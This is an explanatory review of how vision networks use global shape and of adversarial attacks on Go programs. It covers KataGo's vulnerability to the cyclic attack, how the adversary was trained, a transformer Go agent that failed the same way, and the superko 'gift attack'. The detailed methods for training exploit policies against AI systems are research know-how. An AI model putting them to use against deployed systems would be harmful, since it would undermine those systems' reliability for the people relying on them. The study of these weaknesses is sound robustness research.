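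The sawtooth result also doesn't show that VGG-19 had no information about overall form. The jagged edge introduces a strong local cue, and VGG-19 often classified the images as curly-haired dogs such as poodles. A network that used both local cues and overall form could still misclassify the images if the local cue outweighed overall form. The rearranged pictures are better evidence, and VGG-19 lost some confidence on those. On average, it gave the labels 2.26 times as much probability when the silhouettes were intact as when they were rearranged.

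Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, used a larger set of animal silhouettes and a neater alteration. They cut each animal along a horizontal line, flipped the lower half left to right and rejoined the halves. This kept nearly all of the outline but left the legs facing the wrong way. Elder's university, York, calls the results "Frankensteins". People recognised fewer of the Frankensteins than of the whole animals, while the CNNs did about equally well on both.

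Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) object in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that the flip does not change a symmetrical shape and that a plain black silhouette can hide small changes in arrangement. A more basic problem is that both silhouette studies depend on a model failing to react. A model that gives the same answer to an intact and a rearranged animal may be unable to use arrangement, or it may use arrangement when necessary and rely on the parts when the arrangement makes no sense.

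### Missing and shuffled patches

Early transformer researchers drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of result. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out randomly chosen 16×16 patches of ImageNet photographs. With half the patches blacked out, DeiT-S, a ViT with 22 million parameters, still classified 70 per cent of the images correctly. ResNet-50, with 23 million parameters, classified 0.1 per cent correctly, no better than guessing. DeiT-B, a larger ViT, was still 37 per cent accurate with nine tenths of the image missing.

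The two networks were similar in size but trained differently. DeiT was trained on heavily altered images, and the ResNet-50 was not. Burgert and colleagues later found that a modern training recipe alone more than doubled the share of accuracy that a ResNet-50 kept when they shuffled an image's pieces. The occlusion also suits a ViT because each black square exactly fills one of its patches. The damage stays within some tokens and leaves the rest intact, and attention can give the black tokens little weight. A CNN's filters run across the edges of the squares and respond to a grid of sharp lines that no training photograph contained.

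Occlusion is a weak test of whether a model notices arrangement, because the remaining patches stay in place. A model that relied entirely on texture could also do well with half the picture missing, as Naseer and colleagues note.

They therefore cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces. The ViTs kept more of their accuracy than the CNNs did. The ViTs' accuracy peaked when the cuts matched their 14×14 patches, because shuffling then changed only the order of the tokens, while other cuts also damaged their contents. So the ViTs' accuracy depended more on whether individual patches were intact than on how much the whole picture was broken up.

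Naseer and colleagues also trained a ViT without position vectors. It classified ordinary photographs reasonably well and withstood shuffling even better. In the attention formula, swapping two patches only swaps their rows in Q, K and V. The extra classification token still gives each value the same weight, so the weighted average doesn't change. The same holds in every later layer, so a ViT without position vectors gives exactly the same answer for every order of the patches. Unlike in a BagNet, one patch can change how the network uses another, but the network has no information about which patches were next to each other.

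Naseer and colleagues counted the ViT's tolerance of shuffling as a strength and credited it to the model's flexible receptive field. But a classifier can score well on shuffled images because it ignores how the parts are arranged. Similarly, someone who identified words only by counting how often each letter appears would do just as well with the letters shuffled, but couldn't tell "listen" from "silent".

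Qin, Zhang and colleagues argue for this second reading in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021). They found that ViTs often gave the original class, with high confidence, to shuffled images that people could hardly recognise. A ViT they trained on shuffled images alone classified 79.1 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, only about 5 points below the same ViT with normal training. On ImageNet-R, a set of cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes, it lost 17 points, nearly half of the normal ViT's accuracy. Patches without their arrangement are thus almost enough to classify ImageNet photographs, as they were for BagNets, but they are much less useful when the style of the picture changes.

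Qin and colleagues discouraged a ViT from using such cues by training it to spread its confidence evenly over all classes when they had randomly rotated an image's patches. This raised its accuracy slightly, from 50.8 to 52.4 per cent on corrupted images and from 20.3 to 21.4 per cent on ImageNet-R.

Tolerance of shuffling doesn't prove that a classifier ignores arrangement either. People coped with Burgert's 6×6 shuffle better than any of the models did. People certainly use arrangement, but they can also recognise a dog from its nose alone. The shuffling experiments lack pictures that can't be identified from their parts alone.

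### Two animals from the same pieces

A visual anagram is a set of pieces that forms different pictures when rearranged. Doshi and colleagues made pairs of animal images this way, each from 16 square pieces. In one pair, for example, the same pieces show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

The pieces come from a diffusion model, a program that starts from random noise and removes a little at each step until it has a picture matching a written description. At every step, the researchers had the model estimate the noise twice. The first estimate used the picture as it stood and a description of a wolf. The second used the picture with its 16 squares rearranged and a description of an elephant. They put the second estimate back into the original order, added it to the first and used the sum to remove noise from the picture. Each step therefore made the same pieces look more like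 a wolf in one order and more like an elephant in the other. The descriptions all asked for simple black paint on a grey background, so that the surfaces would look alike.

The full set has 72 pairs drawn from nine animals. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly, and the configural shape score (CSS) is the share of pairs it gets right:

CSS = pairs with both animals correct / all pairs

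Random guessing among nine animals would succeed on 1 pair in 81. A model that ignored arrangement would give the same answer to both pictures, so it could classify half of the images correctly and still score zero. Weakening a model's use of texture can raise its shape bias, but it can raise this score only if the model also gets better at recognising the two layouts.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The table gives the scores they report for eight of them, with ordinary ImageNet accuracy (first guess only) where reported.

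| | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs correct (of 72) | CSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | ImageNet labels | 41% | 2 | 3% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | ImageNet labels | 55% | 1 | 1% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | ImageNet labels | 61% | 4 | 6% |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | ImageNet labels | – | 12 | 17% |
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 76% | 17 | 24% |
| DINOv2-B/14 (ViT) | Images without labels | 84% | 44 | 61% |
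| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 75% | 56 | 78% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 (ViT) | Images with captions | – | 56 | 78% |

The best models came close to the score of people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second.

The BagNets serve as a check on whether a model could identify the animal from the new edges where the pieces meet, without using the layout. A BagNet's squares can straddle these edges, but it still scored close to chance, so the edges alone don't seem to be enough.

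A low score could also mean that a model trained on photographs can't cope with paintings. Doshi and colleagues partly address this with their finding that ResNets trained on stylised images, which look like paintings, had a much higher shape bias than ordinary ones but hardly any higher CSS. *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024) reported a similar result with an earlier measure, which compares how much a network's inner description of a photograph changes when the photograph is moved, turned or resized and when it is scrambled. To get a perfect score of 1, a network must ignore moving, turning and resizing but react fully to scrambling. Stylised training raised ResNet-50's score only from 0.242 to 0.250. All 92 models, including seven ViTs, scored low, largely because they reacted too little to scrambling.

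### Architecture or training

The two ViT-B/16 models in the table have the same basic architecture and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but the one trained on class labels got 17 of the 72 pairs right and the one trained on captions got 56. ResNet-50 and the label-trained ViT differed by only five pairs, which could easily be chance. *When Models See Wholes*, a poster by the same group (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), reports that CNNs and ViTs trained on labels both fail the anagrams, even when their accuracy on ordinary images is the same.

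That supports the half of the original suspicion about CNNs, which make poor use of global arrangement when trained on ImageNet labels, but transformers trained on labels do too. A transformer can compare distant patches in one layer, but it won't necessarily learn to if it can get the right label without doing so. BagNets and the ViT trained on shuffled images show that ImageNet rarely requires such comparisons.

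Architecture may still matter among the highest-scoring models, which were all ViTs and do use attention between distant patches. Doshi and colleagues altered DINOv2 after training so that, in one part of the network at a time, each patch could attend only to patches one or two steps away. This sharply lowered the configural score when applied to the middle layers, while blocking attention to nearby patches instead barely changed it. The label-trained ViT depended less on distant patches.

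According to the 2026 poster, high-scoring models also keep position information into their deeper layers, while each patch's content picks up context from distant parts of the image. Blocking that context in the middle layers sharply lowered the configural score. In Naseer's experiments, by contrast, removing the position vectors from a ViT trained on labels did little harm.

None of the CNNs among the 86 models was trained the way the best ViTs were. Some learned from very large image collections, but none was trained on captions or by DINOv2's method. The caption-trained ViTs also learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of captions from the effect of more data. With the same training, a CNN might do just as well as these ViTs, or it might still score well below SigLIP.

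Work on other tasks suggests that CNNs can learn arrangement when training rewards it. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports that, in two CNNs trained to recognise faces, changing the arrangement of the features altered the networks' descriptions of a face more than changing the features themselves did. The comparison is loose because it is hard to say how large a shift is equivalent to a different mouth, but the CNNs clearly responded to the shifts. Every face has the same parts in roughly the same places, so a network presumably has to learn small differences in layout to tell people apart. Doshi (2025) found that CNNs given further training on finding contours could link separate edge fragments into one long contour, much as people do.

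None of these pictures is an attack, because nobody searched for the arrangement that would most mislead a particular model. But the anagram study did include adversarially trained CNNs. Those trained with larger perturbation budgets had a higher shape bias but about the same configural score. A CNN can therefore become harder to fool with small pixel changes without getting better at using arrangement. Across all 86 models, configural score correlated with accuracy on noisy images (0.81), but the noise was random rather than adversarial, and the high scorers also differed from the rest in their training data and methods.

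## The cyclic attack on convolutional Go programs

The clearest case of an attack that seems to exploit a CNN's weakness with large shapes comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program plays like a beginner, yet it wins 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's developer has suggested that this weakness is partly due to the convolutional network.

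### The rules that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and a group of two has six. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes all its stones.

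A group becomes permanently safe, or alive, if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but a stone played in one would have no liberties while the other stayed open. A surrounded group that can't make two eyes is dead, unless it can first capture some of the stones around it. When two such groups surround each other, the one with more liberties usually captures the other first. At the end of the game, a player scores one for every point they occupy or surround, so capturing a single large group can reverse the result.

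A group is cyclic if it forms a closed loop around enemy stones. It follows the same rules as any other group. If the opponent surrounds it from outside, it needs two eyes or must win the race to capture the stones inside or outside it.

### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu developed KataGo, and Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how it works. The network takes a position and produces two main outputs. The policy gives every legal move a probability of being the best one, and the value estimates who will win. KataGo then uses tree search to look ahead. It starts from the current position and follows a line of possible moves, at each step taking the move with the highest

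V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here V is the average value of the positions already examined after that move, P is the policy's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all moves available at that point. When the line reaches a position not yet in the tree, KataGo adds it, evaluates it with the network and updates the averages above it, which completes one visit.

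Suppose the search has made 100 visits from some position. It has tried move A 80 times, with an average value of 0.90 and a policy probability of 0.60. It has tried move B only 4 times, with an average value of 0.88 and a policy probability of 0.05. A scores 0.90 + 1.1 × 0.60 × 10/81, or 0.98, and B scores 0.88 + 1.1 × 0.05 × 10/5, or 0.99. The search therefore tries B next, even though its average value is slightly lower, because it has tried B far less often.

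Search corrects many of the network's mistakes by looking ahead, where it can find that a move that looks good at first allows a capture a few moves later. But the network also evaluates every unfinished position in the search tree. If it misjudges a ring in all of them, the search will find the danger only when it reaches the capture itself.

KataGo learned from games against itself, so it had little training on the kinds of positions that rarely came up in them. Training moves the policy towards the moves its search favoured and the value towards the actual results. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search, the version they attacked plays like a weak professional, and that with more than about 128 visits per move, it plays better than any human.

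### Training the adversary

The adversary has a convolutional network with KataGo's design but only 6 blocks of layers, compared with the victim's 40. Wang and colleagues started it with random weights and trained it in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, since the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.

They also changed the search. An ordinary Go program searches as if its opponent chose moves the same way it does. On KataGo's turns, the adversary's search instead runs KataGo's network and samples a reply from its policy. This models KataGo accurately when KataGo plays without search, and approximately when it plays with search. A more accurate version runs a full search for each of KataGo's replies, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. Most of the experiments used the first version,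 with 600 visits for the adversary.

An adversary with random weights would lose every game against a strong opponent and learn slowly, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved to a stronger version each time the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary reached the strongest version, they gradually raised the victim's visits to 131,072.

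Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The researchers patched KataGo to stop it from passing while the result could still change, and that adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the training against the patched program, the resulting adversary used the cyclic attack.

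After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was capturing large groups of many shapes, including some rings, but it won almost no games against a victim with 4,096 visits. By 270 million steps, the groups it captured were mostly rings. It began to win consistently against victims that used search only near the end of training, at around 500 million steps. By then its traps took more moves to close. The whole run used about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo, and an earlier version trained with 7.6 per cent won 94 per cent of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

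### One game, stage by stage

According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary forms an inner group, KataGo surrounds it, and the adversary then surrounds KataGo's encircling stones. Wang and colleagues go through one such game in detail, in which KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits and the adversary plays White.

The adversary opens poorly, and KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is above 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20 the adversary starts a small group, dead by normal standards, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it plays close to the edges, which leaves the centre to KataGo. KataGo becomes so strong there that it can apparently safely ignore some of the adversary's later moves in the area.

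KataGo's stones go round the small group and link up, forming the ring. At move 74 the adversary begins to use its "dead" stones in a wider encirclement, and over more than 100 moves it closes in on the ring from outside. Until move 189 KataGo could save the ring with a simple move that even a player with only a few months' experience might find, but it plays elsewhere. After that the ring can't escape and KataGo has lost, though the game continues for another 109 moves.

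In most of the games it loses, KataGo predicts a win with over 99 per cent confidence for most of the game. The estimate then drops sharply, often one move before the capture.

### More search

The table shows how often the adversary beat the unpatched KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
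| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance. The ten-million-visit figure may also slightly overstate the attack's strength, because KataGo had to split that search across 1,024 parallel threads, which makes each visit less useful. Even so, ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer, and KataGo still lost most of the games. The adversary's margins were large, from 89.5 to 167.5 points in the wins that *Adversarial policies in Go* lists at this setting.

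More search does help. Wang's team took ten games KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions when it searched with the original 1,600 visits, but a winning move in eight of them with 500,000.

The fully trained adversary partly makes up for this by setting deeper traps. In its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 moves in the earlier games. In five positions from games against a million-visit KataGo, KataGo failed to find a winning move even with a billion visits.

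### People and other programs

The adversary plays poorly apart from this one strategy. It earned a beginner's rank after over 2,300 games against the public on an online Go server. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly, as the project's page *Human games* reports. Yet the adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Wu, quoted by Scientific American, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

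People can learn the attack too. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes how Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and a member of Wang's team, beat KataGo without a computer's help after studying the adversary's games. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, though a professional with that advantage would hardly ever lose to anyone. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits.

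The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had never met. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). Its search still used KataGo's network to predict replies, so it repeatedly mispredicted its opponents' moves. Even so, when Wu gave test positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and another program, MiniGo, all three badly misjudged the rings, as KataGo did. Other players have since used the attack by hand against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Fine Art and Sai.

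All the programs that Wu tested by hand combine a convolutional network with search and self-play. Their shared failure could come from any of these three, or from how rarely rings appear in ordinary games.

### The case for blaming convolution

In an online discussion of the attack, Wu explained that each convolutional layer combines only neighbouring points, so the network has to count the liberties of a long group by passing partial counts from stone to stone, layer after layer. He compared this to a game of telephone.

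He gives the example of a stone with one liberty of its own that receives a count of three liberties from its eastern neighbour and one from its western neighbour. The stone passes a count of four to the west and two to the east, and its own estimate for the whole group is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. If the group never loops back on itself, each partial count comes from a separate branch, so the method gives the right answer (with a correction for empty points that touch the group in more than one place).

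On a ring the partial counts have no end at which to stop. Number the stones clockwise, let ℓ(i) be the liberties credited to stone i, and let mₖ(i) be the count that stone i passes clockwise after layer k. The procedure is then

mₖ(i) = ℓ(i) + mₖ₋₁(i − 1), starting from m₀ = 0

In a ring of 20 stones with 4 liberties in total, the clockwise count has gone all the way round after 20 layers and correctly equals 4. After 40 layers it has gone round twice and equals 8. The anticlockwise count also equals 8, so adding the two at a stone with no liberty of its own would give 16. The group would then look very safe, even though a ring with 4 liberties may be about to lose a capturing race.

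This sketch is simplified. Each of KataGo's layers has its own weights, so a real network need not repeat exactly the same step and could learn to stop after one circuit. To count liberties correctly on every shape, however, it would need some record of which ones it had already included. This makes the correct procedure more complicated, and ordinary games do little to train it. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are very common, and a few layers can cover the whole shape. Wu was over 70 per cent confident in the general explanation that the weakness comes from combining a convolutional network with scarce data.

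A second shortcut fails on rings in a similar way. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a rule of thumb for telling whether an eye is real. If the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it, the eye is usually false, meaning that the stones around it are not securely connected and the opponent may eventually be able to fill it. In a ring, stones that look disconnected near the eye can be connected around the rest of the ring. Two eyes that look false can then keep the group alive, a shape known as the two-headed dragon. It also confuses people at first, though they usually understand it once someone explains it.

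The eye rule would tend to make a network evaluate a living ring as dead, whereas the liberty count would make it evaluate a dying ring as safe. Either error could help the attack, depending on which group the network misjudges, but evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

### Testing the explanation

KataGo's network can take in the whole ring, contrary to the simplest version of the argument. Each of its blocks contains two 3×3 convolutions, so its 40 blocks contain 80, and a 5×5 convolution comes before them. Information can therefore travel 82 points in every direction, and 18 are enough to cross the board. It can also follow a ring of 40 stones round twice. Wu's explanation requires this long reach, because a count can include the same liberty twice only if it goes too far round the ring.

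KataGo can also combine information from the whole board in one step. In two or three of its blocks, and again near the outputs, a global pooling layer computes the average and maximum of some features over all the points and feeds the results back to every point. Wu explains in the Go Magic interview that a local decision may depend on a fight in the opposite corner or on who is ahead. In his 2019 experiments, a network without global pooling needed about 1.6 times as much training to reach the same strength.

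Pooling is still a poor way to trace a ring, because it ignores position, like the averaging in a BagNet, and so doesn't record which stones are connected. It would help only if earlier layers had already computed the connections. A total lack of global information therefore can't explain KataGo's failure, but the failure is compatible with Wu's claim that the network processes connections locally.

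Edited positions provide better evidence. Wu reports that KataGo's misjudgement goes away when he breaks the ring, even if the inner group stays surrounded and the other features that matter to the fight stay the same. The error appears whether most of the ring's liberties are outside it or shared with the inner group. Surrounded groups or complicated fights in general are therefore unlikely to be the cause.

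Wang and colleagues used similar edits to look inside KataGo's network. The two positions in each pair differed by one or two stones, with the ring closed in one and broken in the other. Both had the same best move, the same player ahead and the same safety for every group. Wang and colleagues ran both positions through the network without search and compared the numbers in each layer. A layer has 256 channels, each a 19×19 grid with one number for every point on the board.

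In layer 25 the two positions produced fairly similar numbers, but in layer 26 two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out in a position built by hand and in one from a real game. They differed less in a pair where the ring was safe anyway, and there was nothing unusual about them in a control pair where the ring was already broken and the researchers moved a stone without closing it. A later version of KataGo, with some ring positions added to its training, also differed from the original mainly in these channels.

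So the network responds to whether a ring is closed, which is further evidence that the information gets that far. But the study does not show what these channels compute. They might hold an inflated liberty count, a judgement about eyes or something that follows from an earlier mistake. Differences between the original and retrained networks were already growing by layer 21, and Wang and colleagues accept that the problem may not start at layer 26. A more direct test would be to change only these channels and see whether KataGo's judgement improves.

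KataGo's design poses a problem for the liberty-counting explanation because the input already marks every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties. The network therefore doesn't need to count them in the last stages of a capture, yet its confidence often collapses only one move before the ring is captured. An inflated count could explain why KataGo fails to react while the ring still has many liberties, but probably not why it stays confident when the input shows only two. At that point the network may be wrong about something else, such as whether the ring has eyes or can capture the stones around it.

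The adversary is also a CNN, and its six-block network uses the same kind of convolutions as KataGo's but far fewer of them. Rings appear in nearly every game it plays, though, and it learned to evaluate them well enough to win. Its estimates during these games also change more gradually than KataGo's. In four of ten losses that Wang's team examined, it failed to capture a ring when it could have, partly because it hadn't modelled KataGo's search and perhaps also because it evaluated the ring incorrectly. Still, its success suggests that KataGo's training games matter at least as much as any limit on what convolution can represent.

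Self-play could leave the same weakness in a network of any design, because if neither side ever tries to build and surround a ring, neither learns to defend one. Wu partly blames this lack of practice, but adds that without it a CNN will tend to learn a procedure that works only on groups without loops. When asked whether a transformer would do better, Wu thought it "could go either way". A transformer later lost to cyclic attacks too, according to *Beyond the Board*, so convolution can't be the whole cause.

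## A Go agent rebuilt as a transformer

Local processing may be why KataGo, which uses a CNN, misjudges large rings of stones. In *Beyond the Board*, Tseng and colleagues replaced the CNN with a transformer, which can process the whole board at once, and kept the same kind of training. They hoped the new program would judge these rings better, but it lost 78 per cent of its games to an adversary trained against it. It lost much as KataGo does, by building a large ring and failing to detect the danger.

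### Training on its own games

The new program differs from KataGo only in the layers between the inputs and the outputs. The final ViT has 16 of these layers and 29 million parameters, compared with 47 million in the 40-block CNN that first lost to the cyclic attack.

Other researchers had already trained transformers to play Go, but on games played by CNNs or people. A transformer trained on games by a CNN such as KataGo might also learn the CNN's misjudgements. Tseng's ViT learned only from games that ViTs played against themselves, so it can't have copied its weakness with rings from a CNN.

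The researchers first trained a 4-layer ViT, because a small network produces games quickly. When its progress slowed, they trained an 8-layer ViT on its games and then continued self-play with the new network. They later switched to the 16-layer ViT in the same way. As a control, they also trained a small 10-block CNN with the same self-play settings.

Training the ViT took 1,247 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is the work one V100 graphics chip does in a day. An efficient run would have taken an estimated 563, but the researchers ran the network at a higher numerical precision than it needed. KataGo's 2022 network took about 21,700 GPU-days, so by the efficient estimate the ViT had less than 3 per cent as much training.

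### How strong it was

Weak programs lose for many reasons, so beating one would prove little. Tseng and colleagues therefore measured the ViT's strength by playing it against several KataGo networks and converting the results to Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. With 32,768 visits per move, the ViT's estimated rating was 3,863, slightly below 3,877, then the highest rating any human had reached. With 65,536 visits, it was 3,974. Both figures are rough because they depend on an earlier estimate of how KataGo compares with human players.

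The ViT also played 1,000 ranked games on KGS, a public Go server, where it rose to ninth place, ahead of several KataGo bots. Strong professionals rarely play there, so the researchers paid two of them to play three games against the ViT. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, the ViT beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points. It then lost to Ryan Li, a 4-dan, who played the "Flying Dagger", a notoriously difficult corner opening. Li agreed to avoid it in a second game, which the ViT won by 4 points.

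Three games are too few to establish a rating, but together with the other results they make it hard to dismiss the ViT as a weak player. However, KataGo's December 2023 network had an estimated rating of 3,951 with only 64 search visits, and the ViT needed about a thousand times as many to play at that level.

Early versions of KataGo also misplayed the Flying Dagger, the sequence the ViT lost to. KataGo's developers fixed this by adding positions from the sequence to the training games. The ViT's training didn't include those positions, and it seems to have developed the same weakness. So at least one weakness unrelated to rings appeared in both architectures when they were trained by self-play without those positions.

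### Attacking the transformer

Tseng and colleagues first tried the adversary that Wang's team had trained against KataGo, without changing it. The adversary won 2.5 per cent of its games against the ViT at 512 visits. Even this low rate matters, because the adversary plays like a beginner, and a beginner should win no games against an opponent of professional strength. It had won about as often against ELF OpenGo, a CNN program that it had not been trained against either.

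Next they retrained the adversary against the ViT, which would have looked nearly immune if tested only against the old adversary. They started with the ViT using a single visit and doubled the visits each time the adversary was winning most of its games, to at most 2,048. The retrained adversary won 78 per cent of its games against the ViT at 65,536 visits, at least 32 times as much search as it had faced in training.

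Retraining the adversary took an estimated 409 GPU-days, almost three quarters of what it took to train the ViT. With the adversary's original training included, the attack used nearly five times as much computing as the ViT's training, whereas the attacks on KataGo used a small fraction of what KataGo's training did. The ratio is high mainly because the ViT's training was short, so it doesn't show that the transformer was harder to break. Tseng's team used 293 and 1,098 GPU-days to retrain cyclic adversaries against two later versions of KataGo, and the 409 for the ViT falls between them.

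In one game on the project's website, the adversary claims the centre at move 17 and has a group there by move 49. The ViT surrounds this group with a ring of stones, completed at move 248, while the adversary encloses the ring from outside. The ViT captures the inner group at move 255, which should end the danger, but the adversary plays back into the space and forms another group. From move 283 the ring can no longer be saved, and the adversary captures it at move 335.

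Kellin Pelrine, the amateur who had beaten KataGo without a computer's help, also beat the ViT this way when it played at 65,536 visits. Pelrine gave the stones surrounding the ring plenty of liberties, so that the ViT would have to detect the danger many moves ahead to escape. The ViT's position was hopeless after move 208, and it resigned at move 244. This was the easiest of the attacks Pelrine copied by hand in this study.

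People have no trouble defending against these attacks. The adversary's group inside the ring has few liberties and no way out, so they can usually capture it before the adversary captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues think an amateur would get this right almost every time.

### Whether it is the same weakness

Two networks can lose the same kind of game for different reasons. The writer Gwern, who had suspected that convolution caused the weakness, conceded in the comments on *Beyond the Board* that this guess looked wrong, but said the attack on the ViT looked distinctly different from the original. The retrained adversary does play differently, making a smaller group inside the ring, placing the ring nearer the centre and leaving the board very crowded.

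Wu replied that the particular variant probably means little. There are many kinds of ring fight, and an adversary that finds one that works doesn't need to find others.

The control experiment supports Wu's view. The adversary trained against the ViT also beat the 10-block CNN easily, despite never having trained against the CNN. If it were exploiting a weakness specific to attention, it should have done much worse against a network with no attention layers. Transfer in the other direction, from KataGo to the ViT, was much weaker but also supports that view.

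A position that the researchers built by hand on an 11×11 board gives more direct evidence. Black is winning, but over ten trials with 512 visits each, the ViT gave White an average win probability of 79.9 per cent. When the researchers broke the ring by swapping one stone, the ViT's estimate for White correctly fell to 1.7 per cent. Breaking the ring also eliminates KataGo's errors. With 2,048 visits the ViT judged the original position correctly too, so a moderate amount of search was enough to correct the network on a board this small.

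### Whether the network was too shallow

Tseng and colleagues conclude from results on small boards that making the 16-layer ViT slightly deeper would make no difference to its vulnerability, but they leave open whether a much deeper ViT would be less vulnerable. If the ViT's only problem were having too few layers to analyse a large ring, it should do better than a CNN on small boards, where rings are shorter and there is less to keep track of. But it was still highly vulnerable on 13×13 boards, and KataGo's CNN had been vulnerable on boards down to 12×12.

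In principle, attention can follow a ring in very few layers. If each stone starts with links to its neighbours, one layer can combine those links with the neighbours' own links to reach stones two places away. Each further layer can double the distance, so five layers could reach thirty-two places, enough to trace any ring that fits comfortably on the board. Sixteen layers therefore don't look like a hard limit, though training may not find this method, and it may not work on groups with many branches.

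KataGo's CNN was also deep enough to pass information around a large ring, so neither program seems to fail simply because it can't relate distant parts of the board.

### What the result rules out

Tseng and colleagues write that CNNs "are not the cause" of the weakness. In their experiment, a network without convolutional layers in its main body also developed the weakness, so convolution is not necessary for it. Convolution could still make the weakness worse or make it appear sooner.

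Tseng and colleagues tested the ViT and the control CNN against the original adversary at many points in their training. Both became more vulnerable as they became stronger, but the CNN did so at a lower playing strength. They accept that ViTs may be marginally more robust than CNNs of equal strength. They also mention ResTNet, a hybrid network that handled ring positions somewhat better than a CNN of similar size, though not reliably.

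The ViT is difficult to compare with KataGo itself because they differ in much besides architecture. KataGo's main network had nearly 40 times as much training and plays far better with the same number of visits. The ViT's dependence on search isn't inherent to transformers, since KataGo's own transformer networks, released in 2026, are stronger and more efficient than its earlier ones. The trend in Tseng's experiment gives no reason to expect that a ViT trained as long as KataGo would have learned to handle rings. The ViT's vulnerability appeared early and showed no sign of falling. When the researchers switched to a larger ViT with random initial weights, the vulnerability dropped, then came back quickly as the new network trained on the old one's games.

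The ViT's failure is also compatible with part of Wu's explanation. Wu suggested that KataGo judges a group by passing partial counts from stone to stone, which fails when the stones form a loop. A CNN has to pass information between neighbours, but a transformer may learn to do so too. Trained image ViTs contain attention heads that attend mainly to nearby patches. Nobody has examined whether the Go ViT uses a local procedure like this. If it does, both networks use the same faulty method, which can arise without convolution.

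### Putting rings into KataGo's training

Two other defences in the same study kept the CNN but changed its training. They help show whether the vulnerability comes from the games a network trains on.

KataGo's developers had begun the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games from hand-made positions based on the original adversary's attack. They later added rings found by players online, which raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By December 2023 the resulting network no longer lost to the original adversary.

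The transformer did lose to new adversaries. One that was retrained on rings won 65 per cent of its games against the transformer at 4,096 visits. A second, which the researchers started from an early version that had not yet discovered rings, found a different method, which they named the gift attack.

The gift attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids any move that brings back an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo has one stone inside a dead enemy group and needlessly adds a second next to it. The adversary captures both. Normally KataGo would then capture the stone that took them, and the group would stay dead. But that would return the board to its position before the gift, so the rule forbids it, and the adversary gains time to make its group safe. *Positional adversarial training* describes a game, also on the project's website, in which KataGo makes the gift at move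 344 and the adversary's group has two eyes at move 347. The same thing happens on the other side of the board from move 366, and KataGo loses.

This attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, after about 6 per cent as much training as its victim. It is much less effective against more search, because the damage comes only two or three moves later, where search can find it. Pelrine could copy the attack by hand against KataGo at one visit, but failed at 256 and 512 visits.

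Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions stayed the same when the superko rule changed. The shape is fairly common and almost always harmless, so Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralised and never learned the rare case in which the rule matters. KataGo's input marks the moves that superko forbids, and a CNN should easily detect such a small shape, so the size of its local view can't explain this failure. It looks more like another mistake that rarely leads to a loss in self-play.

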